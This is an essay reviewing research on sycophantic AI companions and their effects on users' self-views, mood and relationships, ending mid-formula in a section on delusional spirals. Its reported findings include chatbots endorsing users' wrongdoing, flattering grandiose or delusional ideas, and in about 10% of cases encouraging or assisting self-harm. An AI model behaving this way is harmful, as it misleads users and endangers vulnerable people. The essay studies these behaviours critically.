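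Even a long-term user might not get from an app what people get from a spouse. Part of the comfort of living with someone who knows your faults is that they could have left and didn't. The people in Finn and Tonsager's study felt that the examiner knew their shortcomings and still liked them. An app stays available to everyone who keeps using it, so users can't tell from its staying whether they are easy to live with.

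Users may also fear rejection by people other than whoever is giving the feedback. If an app says "You let people down," the user could hear a prediction that their friends are about to reject them. The app's criticism would then be frightening even though the app itself won't leave, and users with negative self-views might prefer praise after all.

How people respond to an AI's suggestions slightly supports the idea that they want to recognise themselves in what it says. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people used AI for cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which someone looks for a more helpful way to think about a painful situation. Users often scrutinised and dismissed advice that didn't fit their sense of themselves. But they responded to constructive views that matched their values and felt attainable, so they weren't asking the AI to agree with their worst thoughts. The self-critical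 friend might reject "You're a wonderful friend" and still accept "You're a friend who has been overdoing it and needs to make fewer promises."

### Letting users set the style

One can still argue that users should have the final say, whatever their motives. Adults are free to choose blunt or gentle friends, and they can leave a therapist who annoys them without proving that another would do them more good. If someone with a harsh boss and a critical mother wants one place where nobody finds fault with them, it seems presumptuous for a software company to refuse.

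This argument is strongest for people who have few other sources of support, since they don't need more pushback from a chatbot. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice about health and relationships, some participants valued an agreeable AI because they had nobody comparable to talk to. One said that looking for affirming resources about identifying as a trans man could be disheartening, and that some of what they found, even within the LGBTQ community, was transphobic.

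Other participants in the same study disliked how agreeable chatbots were. One called them "too pro-me", and another worried that they never make you question your own behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar split among ChatGPT users. Some found constant validation therapeutic, while others said it made the feedback meaningless. No single style will suit all of these people, which is a good reason to let them choose.

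But a "supportive" setting could make the app warmer or stop it from volunteering criticism. Users can reasonably ask for both, just as you can ask a friend to hear you out tonight and save the advice for tomorrow. The setting might also make the app tell users they are right when the evidence suggests they aren't, which defeats its own purpose whenever someone wants to know the answer. If the would-be teacher turned it on after a bad day in January and had forgotten about it by June, they would mistake "You're a natural" for an assessment based on the evidence.

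Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles will be enough to prevent harm from sycophancy, because most people in their experiment chose the sycophantic style. By itself this isn't a strong argument, because a defender of autonomy would say the options worked if people knew what they were choosing and wanted it.

The better reply is that people knew little when they chose. They had only three exchanges with each chatbot, and they weren't told that one would agree with them and another would look for flaws. They also couldn't know how several weeks of use might affect them. In a longer experiment by the same team, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to the neutral one. It would be useful to know how many people would still choose the first chatbot if it were labeled as taking the user's side no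 matter what.

### Liking it now and approving of it later

A user can enjoy reading a reply and later wish they hadn't received it. Respect for autonomy seems to require paying more attention to users' considered preferences than to their quick reactions. A considered preference is one that a person would keep after thinking it over and seeing what it led to.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that chats that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were lower when there were signs that an AI had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, and these users often expressed regret.

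How appealing users find a chatbot also changes with time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking or talking about themselves, and others avoided this. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points.

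Across the whole study by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants became sadder about their conversations ending while finding the chatbot less likeable and engaging. Their continued use would be a poor sign of approval. The study tested friendliness and self-disclosure, not affirmation of people's self-views, so it remains a guess that the appeal of praise fades in the same way.

People may also judge affirmation more strictly when they have some distance from it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings that developers can use to train models. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and many of the replies they preferred agreed with something true. In the one collection with enough examples of people making unsupported claims about themselves,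 raters preferred the less agreeable reply more often, by 7.7 percentage points. Someone comparing replies for a dataset is probably calmer than someone who has just confessed to being a bad friend. The rater could therefore be better at judging what the user would want on reflection, or could simply not know how the user feels.

Considered preferences won't always favour honesty. Users in the ChatGPT study discussed a woman who felt that the chatbot had helped her through a divorce, although it flattered her and never challenged her. If she still thinks so two years later, it would be odd to insist that she didn't really want the flattery. But she can't compare her divorce with the one she would have gone through with a more candid companion. A year of flattery might also change what someone is willing to listen to, and their later approval would then be partly a result of it.

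So a company can't find out what users really want just by waiting and asking again, but it can at least ask them at a sensible moment. A user who says on a quiet afternoon "Tell me when I'm making excuses" has probably chosen more carefully than when they give the app a thumbs-down at midnight for doing it. The app should keep following the instruction after one bad rating, but it should stop if the user plainly asks it to, because people are allowed to change their minds about who gets to criticise them.

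## What affirming and challenging chatbots do to users

To test how chatbots affect users, researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots that agree with them, challenge them or stay neutral. These experiments give fairly good evidence that people feel surer they have behaved well after a chatbot agrees with them than after one criticises them. The evidence that agreement changes people's general opinion of themselves is weaker, and two large studies reached different conclusions about it.

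### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how affirming ordinary chatbots are. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked if they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto work. Another AI model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Reddit users and professional columnists had also answered the advice requests, and they endorsed the user's action 39% of the time.

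In the paper's headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did (50% in an earlier version). Taken literally, this is a relative difference, which would put the models at about 58%, or 1.49 times the human rate of 39%. If the gap is in percentage points, the models affirmed users' actions about 87% of the time.

The gap between chatbots and humans is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model's bar with how far it is above the human rate, even for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. No number is 51% higher than zero, so the labels must be percentage points. The Decoder's article *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also reads the chart this way, giving a gap of 38 points for the least affirming model and 55 for the most. Even the least affirming model therefore endorsed users about 77% of the time. Scientific American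 made the gap sound much smaller than it is by writing that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm someone's view.

The 87% is also limited because it covers only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 requests, and its other replies gave advice without a verdict or stayed neutral. The human answers came from strangers and columnists, who are freer to be frank than friends are. Friends might endorse people's actions more often.

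In 2,000 Reddit posts about a conflict, other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. One poster had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". Because the researchers chose only posts that people had condemned, any independent judge would have disagreed with some of the verdicts, but half is still a lot.

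The models differed widely. According to The Decoder, Gemini sided with the posters in 18% of cases and Qwen in 79%. Cheng and colleagues tested all the models between March and August 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the differences suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their models take the user's side.

### Being told you were right

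The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person who posted about it to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a family event, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

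Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends by apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing something about themselves. The table compares people who received endorsement with those who received criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 2.04 higher | 1.45 lower |
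| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 higher | 1.03 lower |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 1.04 higher | 0.49 lower |

The differences were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but a full point is a large change for one short conversation. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

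In the first experiment, some people read a warm, informal version of the reply and others read a neutral, machine-like one. The tone made no clear difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company therefore can't solve the problem by making its chatbot sound less friendly. The result is also encouraging for companions that try to be both kind and honest, because warmth alone didn't make people feel more in the right.

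Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it and their opinion of its quality, but the reply influenced them about as much as when they believed a person had written it. It had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

One possible reason for the effect is that the endorsing chatbot suggested considering the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical chatbot did. Someone who had been an hour late for dinner with their sister could talk to it for eight rounds without it ever mentioning her point of view.

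These experiments had no neutral chatbot to compare the other two with, which is an important weakness. If the endorsed group ends up a point more confident than the criticised group, endorsement may have raised confidence, criticism may have lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took "neutral" replies as mild approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

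The critical chatbot was also quite extreme. In the live experiment, the researchers told it to treat the user's actions as ["unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable"], whatever the user had done. They had asked for conflicts where it was unclear who was to blame, so some of these users had probably done nothing wrong. If those users came away wanting to apologise, the critical chatbot had misled them.

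Ibrahim and colleagues partly filled this gap with an additional experiment on 1,099 people, which compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several points of view. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that criticism may explain a good part of the differences in the table.

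All of this concerns how people judge something they did, which is narrower than how they see themselves. For example, you can decide that you were right not to invite your brother and still think you are a bad brother.

### Agreement about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured people's opinions of themselves, although the conversations were about politics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Three groups talked about gun control, one with a version that validated their views, one with a version that questioned them, and one with a version with no special instructions. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with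 1,019 people, moved on to abortion, immigration and healthcare and used GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people, added Claude and Gemini.

The sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their political attitudes and more certain of them, while the disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is the most direct evidence that an agreeable chatbot can inflate self-views.

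Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both kinds were instructed to push in one direction, but people seemed to notice only when the chatbot pushed against them. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, people similarly trusted the accuracy-focused version less than the ordinary one, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

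If an honest companion reminds the office worker who thinks everyone else is incompetent that a colleague rescued their project, the worker may therefore decide that it is prejudiced against them. The self-critical friend might also distrust a companion that disputes "I'm a terrible friend", thinking it is biased towards being nice, but these experiments didn't test that.

The third experiment tested the effects of a sycophantic chatbot's facts and its validation separately. Some versions gave people facts about the issue, while others simply validated or disagreed with them. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation was mainly responsible for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

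If self-views work like political attitudes, "You're so right about that office" would please the worker without convincing them of much. A list of incidents would be more persuasive, and a companion with a stored memory could choose them selectively, reminding the worker of the two billing errors they caught and never mentioning the failed project. The worker would become more certain of something false even though everything the companion said was true. The difference in persuasiveness also gives some reason to think that acknowledging a feeling is less risky than arguing for the belief behind it.

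Agreement doesn't always strengthen people's opinions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on investing and other decisions, the chatbot's advice on average moved people away from what they were first inclined to do. The vast majority of the experts surveyed had predicted otherwise, according to the abstract quoted by Human Progress. The chatbot favoured people's first inclinations, but it gave about five arguments against them for every eight in favour. People who had already thought of most of the arguments in favour may have found the arguments against more informative.

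Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version did not have this moderating effect. In both early and later tasks, the ordinary version moved people away from their first inclination, while the more sycophantic one had no clear effect. A companion that mostly agrees with people may therefore do little to entrench their views as long as it regularly mentions the other side.

### Three weeks of personal advice

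The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues are closer to how people use companions, because they involved personal problems and one lasted for weeks. They mainly compared the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, which avoids the difficulty with Cheng and colleagues' results.

In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots and then rated the support it had given them. They rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), showing understanding and care (d = 0.54) and making them feel certain about what to do (d = 0.39). The chatbots did not clearly differ in how much practical advice or new perspective people felt they had received.

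Another 592 people first named someone they would normally ask for advice, such as a friend, parent or partner. After talking to a chatbot, they predicted how a conversation with that person about the same problem would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

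Both effects are small, and nobody had to go through with the second conversation. But if people skip it, they miss what the friend would have said. A friend might have known that the user's sister had waited an hour in the cold, which the chatbot could learn only from the user.

The longest study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 American adults. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those given a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations with it, choosing topics from a list. The researchers had picked topics where uncritical support could do some damage, because the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. About 84% of participants with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations.

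The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Result with the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference (d = 0.06) |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | Possibly higher (d = 0.11) |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference (d = 0.01) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference (d = −0.08) |
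| Time spent with other people | No clear difference (d = −0.03) |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | Lower (d = 0.20) |

Three weeks of agreement didn't noticeably inflate people's views of themselves relative to the average person. They may have come to think slightly better of themselves relative to people they knew, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

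The clearest harm was that people in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They saw other people just as much as the neutral group did.

Ibrahim and colleagues think this happened because people compared their friends with the chatbot. A friend who sometimes interrupts or forgets what you told them last week may seem worse once you are used to a chatbot that does neither. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. For those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

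This explanation is plausible but tentative. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be repeated. Because the study compared two chatbots with each other, we can't tell whether the sycophantic one made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied. The effect is too small for most users to notice, although it could matter if it kept growing over several years or affected hundreds of millions of people.

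### Three weeks of being challenged

People seem to have found the challenging chatbot less pleasant. Compared with the sycophantic group, they felt less understood and found the conversations less helpful. They also felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to act on the advice.

People whose chatbot challenged them were also less certain of their views. The sycophantic group was no more certain than the neutral group, which suggests that challenge lowered certainty more than agreement raised it. This is another reason to suspect that the critical chatbot produced much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

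None of this seems to have affected people's general mood. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used the sycophantic chatbot for three weeks did not differ measurably in affective wellbeing (how good or bad they felt) from those who used the neutral or challenging one.

This result gives little support to companies that make their companions agreeable to protect users' wellbeing, or to critics who expect flattery to make people miserable. But the participants were a cross-section of adults, and someone in serious distress might react quite differently to having their reasoning questioned.

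The chatbots in this study also kept no record of earlier conversations, which probably made both kinds less influential than a real companion app would be. A challenge such as "You said the same thing about your last flatmate" is much harder to dismiss than a general counterargument, and praise may also be more convincing from an app with a record of your whole year.

### Why the results on self-ratings might differ

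Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's self-ratings, while Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear effect in a three-week study. These results may be closer than they sound. Based on the reported statistics, the true effect in the three-week study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.17, so a small amount of inflation is still possible. The studies also differed in several ways that could have affected the results.

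The topics gave the chatbots different things to praise. If a chatbot calls your position on gun control well reasoned, it comes close to complimenting your intelligence, one of the traits Rathje and colleagues asked about. If it says your neglect of sleep is understandable, you may feel better about your habits, but you have no new reason to think you are more intelligent than other people.

The comparison groups also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that discussed the same kinds of problem impartially. The experiments on politics used one chatbot that questioned people's beliefs and another that talked about pets. Arguing about abortion could make people feel less intelligent, which would make the effect of agreement look larger. The comparison with the pets conversation doesn't isolate the effect of agreement either, because explaining your politics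 to an attentive listener might itself make you feel thoughtful.

Timing could also explain the difference. Rathje and colleagues studied the effects of brief conversations, when any compliment was still recent. Ibrahim and colleagues compared self-ratings from before and after three weeks, during which work, relationships and other experiences could also have affected how people saw themselves. A boost that lasts an hour would appear in the first study but could easily be missed in the second. It would still matter if the user acted on it during that hour, for example by sending an angry email.

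The last difference is in what people rated. Both studies asked people to compare themselves with others, but the result depends on whom they have in mind. In the three-week study, the effect was slightly larger when people compared themselves with specific people in their lives than with the average person. The office worker might become surer of being cleverer than the colleague at the next desk without ever claiming to be cleverer than most people.

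No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. The comparison group and the timing seem to me most likely to matter in practice, because both would make a temporary difference look like a change in self-view.

Neither study's result on self-ratings separates people who think well of themselves from people who don't. A chatbot that agreed with everything the self-critical friend said might confirm their low opinion of themselves, while one that constantly praised them might raise that opinion or lose credibility. If these effects went in opposite directions, the average change could be close to zero even though many users had changed.

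### Taking on the chatbot's personality

A chatbot might also change how people see themselves without saying anything about them. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 92 American adults, who rated themselves on 20 traits before and after talking to GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The rest discussed topics such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

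The researchers also had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. They then measured how different each person was from the chatbot:

distance = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

where s is the person's rating of themselves on a trait and a is the chatbot's rating of itself, both from 0 to 1. If someone rates themselves 0.5 on a trait and the chatbot's answer is 0.8, that trait adds 0.3 to the distance.

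Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83. Across the 20 traits, that is a drop in the typical gap from about 21 percentage points to 19. The change was smaller and not statistically significant among people who discussed impersonal topics. Longer conversations went with larger shifts, as did more enjoyable ones.

Most people didn't notice a change in how they saw themselves. Of the 46 who discussed personal topics, 33 said there hadn't been one. The traits on the questionnaire rarely came up in the conversations, so direct feedback can't fully explain the change. Li and colleagues suggest that people pick up a chatbot's personality from how it writes, much as friends come to see themselves as more alike.

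Ordinary self-enhancement may be a simpler explanation. If GPT-4o described itself as friendly and patient, anyone who felt a little better about themselves after a pleasant chat would appear to have moved towards it. In that case, a gloomy chatbot would not similarly make people gloomy. Li and colleagues used only the model's default personality, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

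They also report that people who discussed personal topics became more similar to one another. The shift was small, and the statistical test treated 1,035 pairs drawn from the same 46 people as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Nobody knows how long the changes last. If they are real and build up over time, a company could influence how its users see themselves just by choosing its companion's personality.

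### Friendly chat compared with journaling

People can also reflect on their lives by writing in a journal, where they get neither agreement nor disagreement. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 52 participants recruited at a university in Singapore did both. For five evenings, they talked to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes, and for another five they wrote in a journal. Half began with the chatbot and half with the journal.

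Average self-esteem was 2.72 on a four-point scale after the week of journaling and 2.63 after the week of chatting. This difference is very weak evidence that friendly chatbots damage self-esteem. The researchers didn't measure self-esteem at the start, so journaling may have raised it while chatting had no effect.

The difference may also be due to chance. It only just passed the usual 5% cutoff (p = 0.045). It was also one of about ten wellbeing measures, and none of the others showed a clear difference. If neither activity had any effect and the measures were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would pass. The researchers' Bayesian analysis found the data almost equally likely whether or not there was a real difference.

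The experiment also tested friendliness, which isn't the same as affirmation. ChatGPT may have agreed with some participants and gently disagreed with others. At most, the result is a reason to include journaling as a comparison in larger trials, since some of the benefit of a companion may come from putting the day into words.

### What surveys of companion users add

Surveys include people who have used companions for far longer than any of these experiments lasted. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who talked to AI for social purposes. On average, respondents had used their companion for about 19 months and spent five and a half hours a week with it. Sahandi and Banks sorted the respondents into five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who had an intimate bond with it.

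People with closer bonds to the AI reported that their need for relatedness (to feel cared for, be close to someone and belong) was better met. But closeness to the AI was only weakly related to loneliness. A user may feel cared for by a companion and still have nobody to call when they need practical help.

These results don't isolate the effect of affirmation. A companion that praises its users is usually also available at any hour, remembers personal details and asks for nothing in return. Any of these could make people feel cared for. Users also chose their companions and decided how much to talk to them, so people with a greater need for closeness may have formed closer bonds.

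Ibrahim and colleagues mention other surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression. As with loneliness in Gallup's survey, it is unclear which leads to which. The three-week trial found no difference in mood between agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, so a chatbot's agreeableness is probably not the main reason for the link, at least in the short term. Heavy use may still do harm whatever the chatbot says, for instance by keeping people up late.

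## When affirmation helps and when it entrenches harm

Experiments on agreeable chatbots mostly report averages for ordinary adults, who tend to think fairly well of themselves. The same supportive reply may have a very different effect on someone who has low self-esteem, is depressed, or has begun to think they are a prophet. The main worry in all these cases is entrenchment, where a self-view becomes firmer or harder to revise because feedback keeps supporting it. Ashokkumar and Swann think that people who hold on to a low opinion of themselves may not only feel bad but also put up with contemptuous spouses and exploitative employers.

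### Praise and low self-esteem

In *Positive self-statements*, Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009) found in a survey that people often repeat sentences such as "I'm a lovable person" to feel better about themselves, and believe it works. They then tested this in two experiments. According to their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Positive self statements* (2009), people with low self-esteem who repeated the sentence felt worse than those who didn't. People with high self-esteem who repeated it felt only slightly better than those who didn't.

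Among people with low self-esteem, those who concentrated on how the sentence was true felt worse than those who considered how it was both true and untrue. Perhaps trying to think only of reasons why you are lovable makes you notice how quickly the exceptions come to mind. This favours the accurate reply to the self-critical friend, which mentions the three cancellations as well as the drive to hospital.

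An app that has users recite an affirmation every morning closely resembles these experiments. A companion's compliment resembles them less, because the user only reads it, but praise from others can also backfire. Ashokkumar and Swann describe a 2013 study in which Ayduk and colleagues recorded people's blood pressure, facial expressions and posture as they received feedback. People with negative self-views reacted to positive feedback as if it were a threat, while negative feedback seemed to energise them. People with positive self-views showed the opposite pattern.

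Exaggerated praise may make things worse for people with low self-esteem. Brummelman and colleagues (2014) studied inflated praise, which adds a word such as "incredibly" to an ordinary compliment. Children copied a painting, and some then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called their drawing either beautiful or incredibly beautiful. After inflated praise, children with low self-esteem were more likely to avoid difficult pictures when choosing what to draw next, while those with high self-esteem were more willing to try them. The researchers also found that adults were especially likely to give inflated praise to children with low self-esteem.

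The children with low self-esteem may have taken "incredibly beautiful" as a standard they had to keep meeting. If adults react the same way, the self-critical friend might hear "You're a wonderful friend" and put off arranging another dinner for fear of cancelling it and proving the app wrong.

### Compliments that people can accept

Kille and colleagues (2017), whose research Ashokkumar and Swann also describe, found that people with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone else if they thought of it concretely, as a remark about something they had done. Thinking about its general meaning could make it conflict with their self-view. For example, "You got up before dawn to drive someone to hospital" is harder to dispute than "You're a deeply caring person," which can remind the user of all the times they weren't.

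Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Marigold, Holmes and Ross (2007) asked people to write about why their partner admired them, a fairly abstract question. Those with low self-esteem became happier with themselves and the relationship, and the effect lasted at least two weeks. Zunick and colleagues (2015) had people write about why they had succeeded at something, such as speaking in public. Afterwards, people with negative self-views rated their ability higher and kept trying after a later failure.

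The difference is probably that these questions take the admiration or success for granted. Someone explaining why their partner admires them is no longer deciding whether to believe it. A companion could ask the self-critical friend, "Why do you think your friend rang you that morning, rather than somebody else?" This is only fair if the friend did ring, and the user may still dismiss the call by saying that nobody else was awake.

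When someone is upset, any compliment may be the wrong place to start. Denise Marigold and colleagues (2014) compared comforting people through positive reframing, which tries to get them to see the bright side, with telling them that their feelings were normal and understandable. People with low self-esteem were less receptive to positive reframing than people with high self-esteem, but the two groups were about equally receptive to having their feelings acknowledged.

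Cheerful reframing may fail because it implies that the user is wrong to be upset, so they now feel bad about that too. If a user says they are a terrible friend, a companion can avoid this without agreeing with them by saying, "It makes sense that you feel awful about cancelling on her again."

### Affirming something else

A companion can also affirm a part of the user that isn't in dispute. In values-affirmation experiments, people write about something that matters to them, such as family or creativity, before they hear unwelcome news. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) gave women an article linking caffeine to breast disease. Coffee drinkers, who had the most reason to reject it, were more willing to accept it if they had first written about an important value. The usual explanation is that people who have just thought about what is good in their lives have less need to defend themselves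 on one point.

Feeling understood may have a similar effect. Harry Reis and colleagues (2018) found that people became more intellectually humble, meaning more willing to accept that they might be wrong, when they felt others understood, valued and cared about them.

The app could tell the office worker who thinks everyone else is incompetent, "You obviously care about getting the work right", and then bring up the colleague who rescued the project. "You really are the one holding that office together" might feel just as supportive, but it endorses the belief the app needs to question.

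Feeling understood by a chatbot may not be enough to make people more intellectually humble. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot seemed more understanding than their neutral one, but using it for three weeks had no clear effect on intellectual humility. The chatbot also kept telling people they were right, which may have cancelled out any benefit of feeling understood.

### Depression and the search for criticism

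Depressed people usually think poorly of themselves, so Swann's theory predicts that they will look for criticism. Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham tested this in 1992. *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) reports that students with symptoms of depression preferred to interact with people who had evaluated them unfavourably. They also wanted their friends and dating partners to have a relatively negative view of them.

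In one of the 1992 studies, unfavourable feedback upset people with negative self-views, who then asked for more of it. In a separate 1992 paper, Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi found that mildly depressed people were more likely to ask about their weaknesses after favourable feedback than after unfavourable feedback. A companion that tells a depressed user "You're a wonderful friend" may therefore prompt them to list everyone they have let down.

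Critics pointed out that these studies had identified depression with a short questionnaire. People with a clinical diagnosis feel much worse, so they might want praise more and tolerate criticism less. Giesler and colleagues therefore used a structured diagnostic interview to confirm who was clinically depressed. They told participants that two graduate students had each prepared a personality profile of them. They then showed participants a favourable summary of one profile and an unfavourable summary of the other, and said there was only time to see one in full.

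| Group | Chose the unfavourable profile |
|---|---|
| Clinically depressed | 82% |
| Low self-esteem, not depressed | 64% |
| High self-esteem | 25% |

So the critics' prediction was wrong, at least for this choice. Depressed participants also asked less about their strengths when given the chance, even though favourable feedback on these would have matched how they saw themselves. Someone who is depressed may know they are good at their job and still not want to talk about it.

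These harsh self-views may not last. Giesler and colleagues say people's self-esteem tends to return to normal after depression lifts, although the evidence is mixed. A companion that saved "user is a bad friend" to its memory in February could still be repeating it in July, when the user no longer believes it.

### Asking for reassurance

The psychologist James Coyne proposed a different explanation for why depressed people's relationships go wrong, and Thomas Joiner and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. In their account, depressed people badly want to hear that others care about them, but they ask so often that the people around them lose patience. That impatience gives depressed people new reasons to doubt that anyone cares.

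Both explanations can be true of the same person. In 1993, Joiner, Alfano and Metalsky described depressed people as caught between wanting praise and wanting confirmation of how they see themselves. A user might ask "Do you think I'm a terrible friend?", feel better when the app says no, then decide the answer was based on too little information and add evidence against themselves until the app agrees.

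An AI companion could plausibly reinforce either habit. If a depressed user asks for criticism, a sycophantic companion will agree that they are a failure, and the user may become more convinced of it and ask again. If they ask for reassurance, it will provide that too, and they may come back for more as soon as the relief wears off. Both predictions are inferences from research on people.

An AI companion's patience is partly a benefit. Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham found that when students with symptoms of depression wanted negative feedback from their roommates mid-semester, the roommates were more likely to reject them by the end. Someone who takes repeated requests for reassurance to an app may be easier to live with. But a friend who says "You asked me that an hour ago" helps the person notice the repetition. A companion could do this gently by asking, "Has something happened since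 we last talked about it?"

The closest direct evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and another group. Some users consulted Claude compulsively over 40 to more than 300 exchanges, asking about decisions as small as whether to shower or eat first. Others kept asking whether they had been wrong in an argument and accepted each verdict. The analysis can't establish whether these people were depressed, or whether Claude's answers made them ask more.

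*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions and concludes that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in. This would explain why some people find companions therapeutic and others get worse. However, the participants all came from one Chinese-language online community, and interviews can't establish whether the AI makes people sadder or sad people use it more.

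### Grandiose and delusional self-views

A user who thinks they are a genius or a prophet is likely to enjoy talking to a companion that agrees. To study how this can go wrong, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people's chatbot conversations that users or their families had reported as psychologically harmful. Many of the users belonged to a support group. About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and one of the 19 users died by suicide.

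The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. At least 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy (the paper gives two figures, and this is the lower). In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots gave the user or the conversation grand significance. One told a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

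Acknowledging people's feelings wasn't enough in an emergency. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their pain 66% of the time, but discouraged self-harm or directed them to help only 56% of the time. They encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10% of cases.

We can't tell from these logs how common such cases are, because people volunteered them after something had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 contained them, and they had no logs from unharmed users for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary models usually endorse users' actions when they take a side, so harmless conversations may contain nearly as much flattery.

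The logs are also weak evidence about causes. A chatbot may make someone grandiose, or it may give grandiose replies because the person was already grandiose. People worked radio and television into their delusions long before chatbots existed, but this doesn't mean the broadcasts made them ill.

### How a delusion keeps going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to work out who influences whom. They seem to have used the same 19 people's logs, so their results aren't an independent confirmation. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and its influence fades over time:

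influence after t turns = β × e^(−λt)

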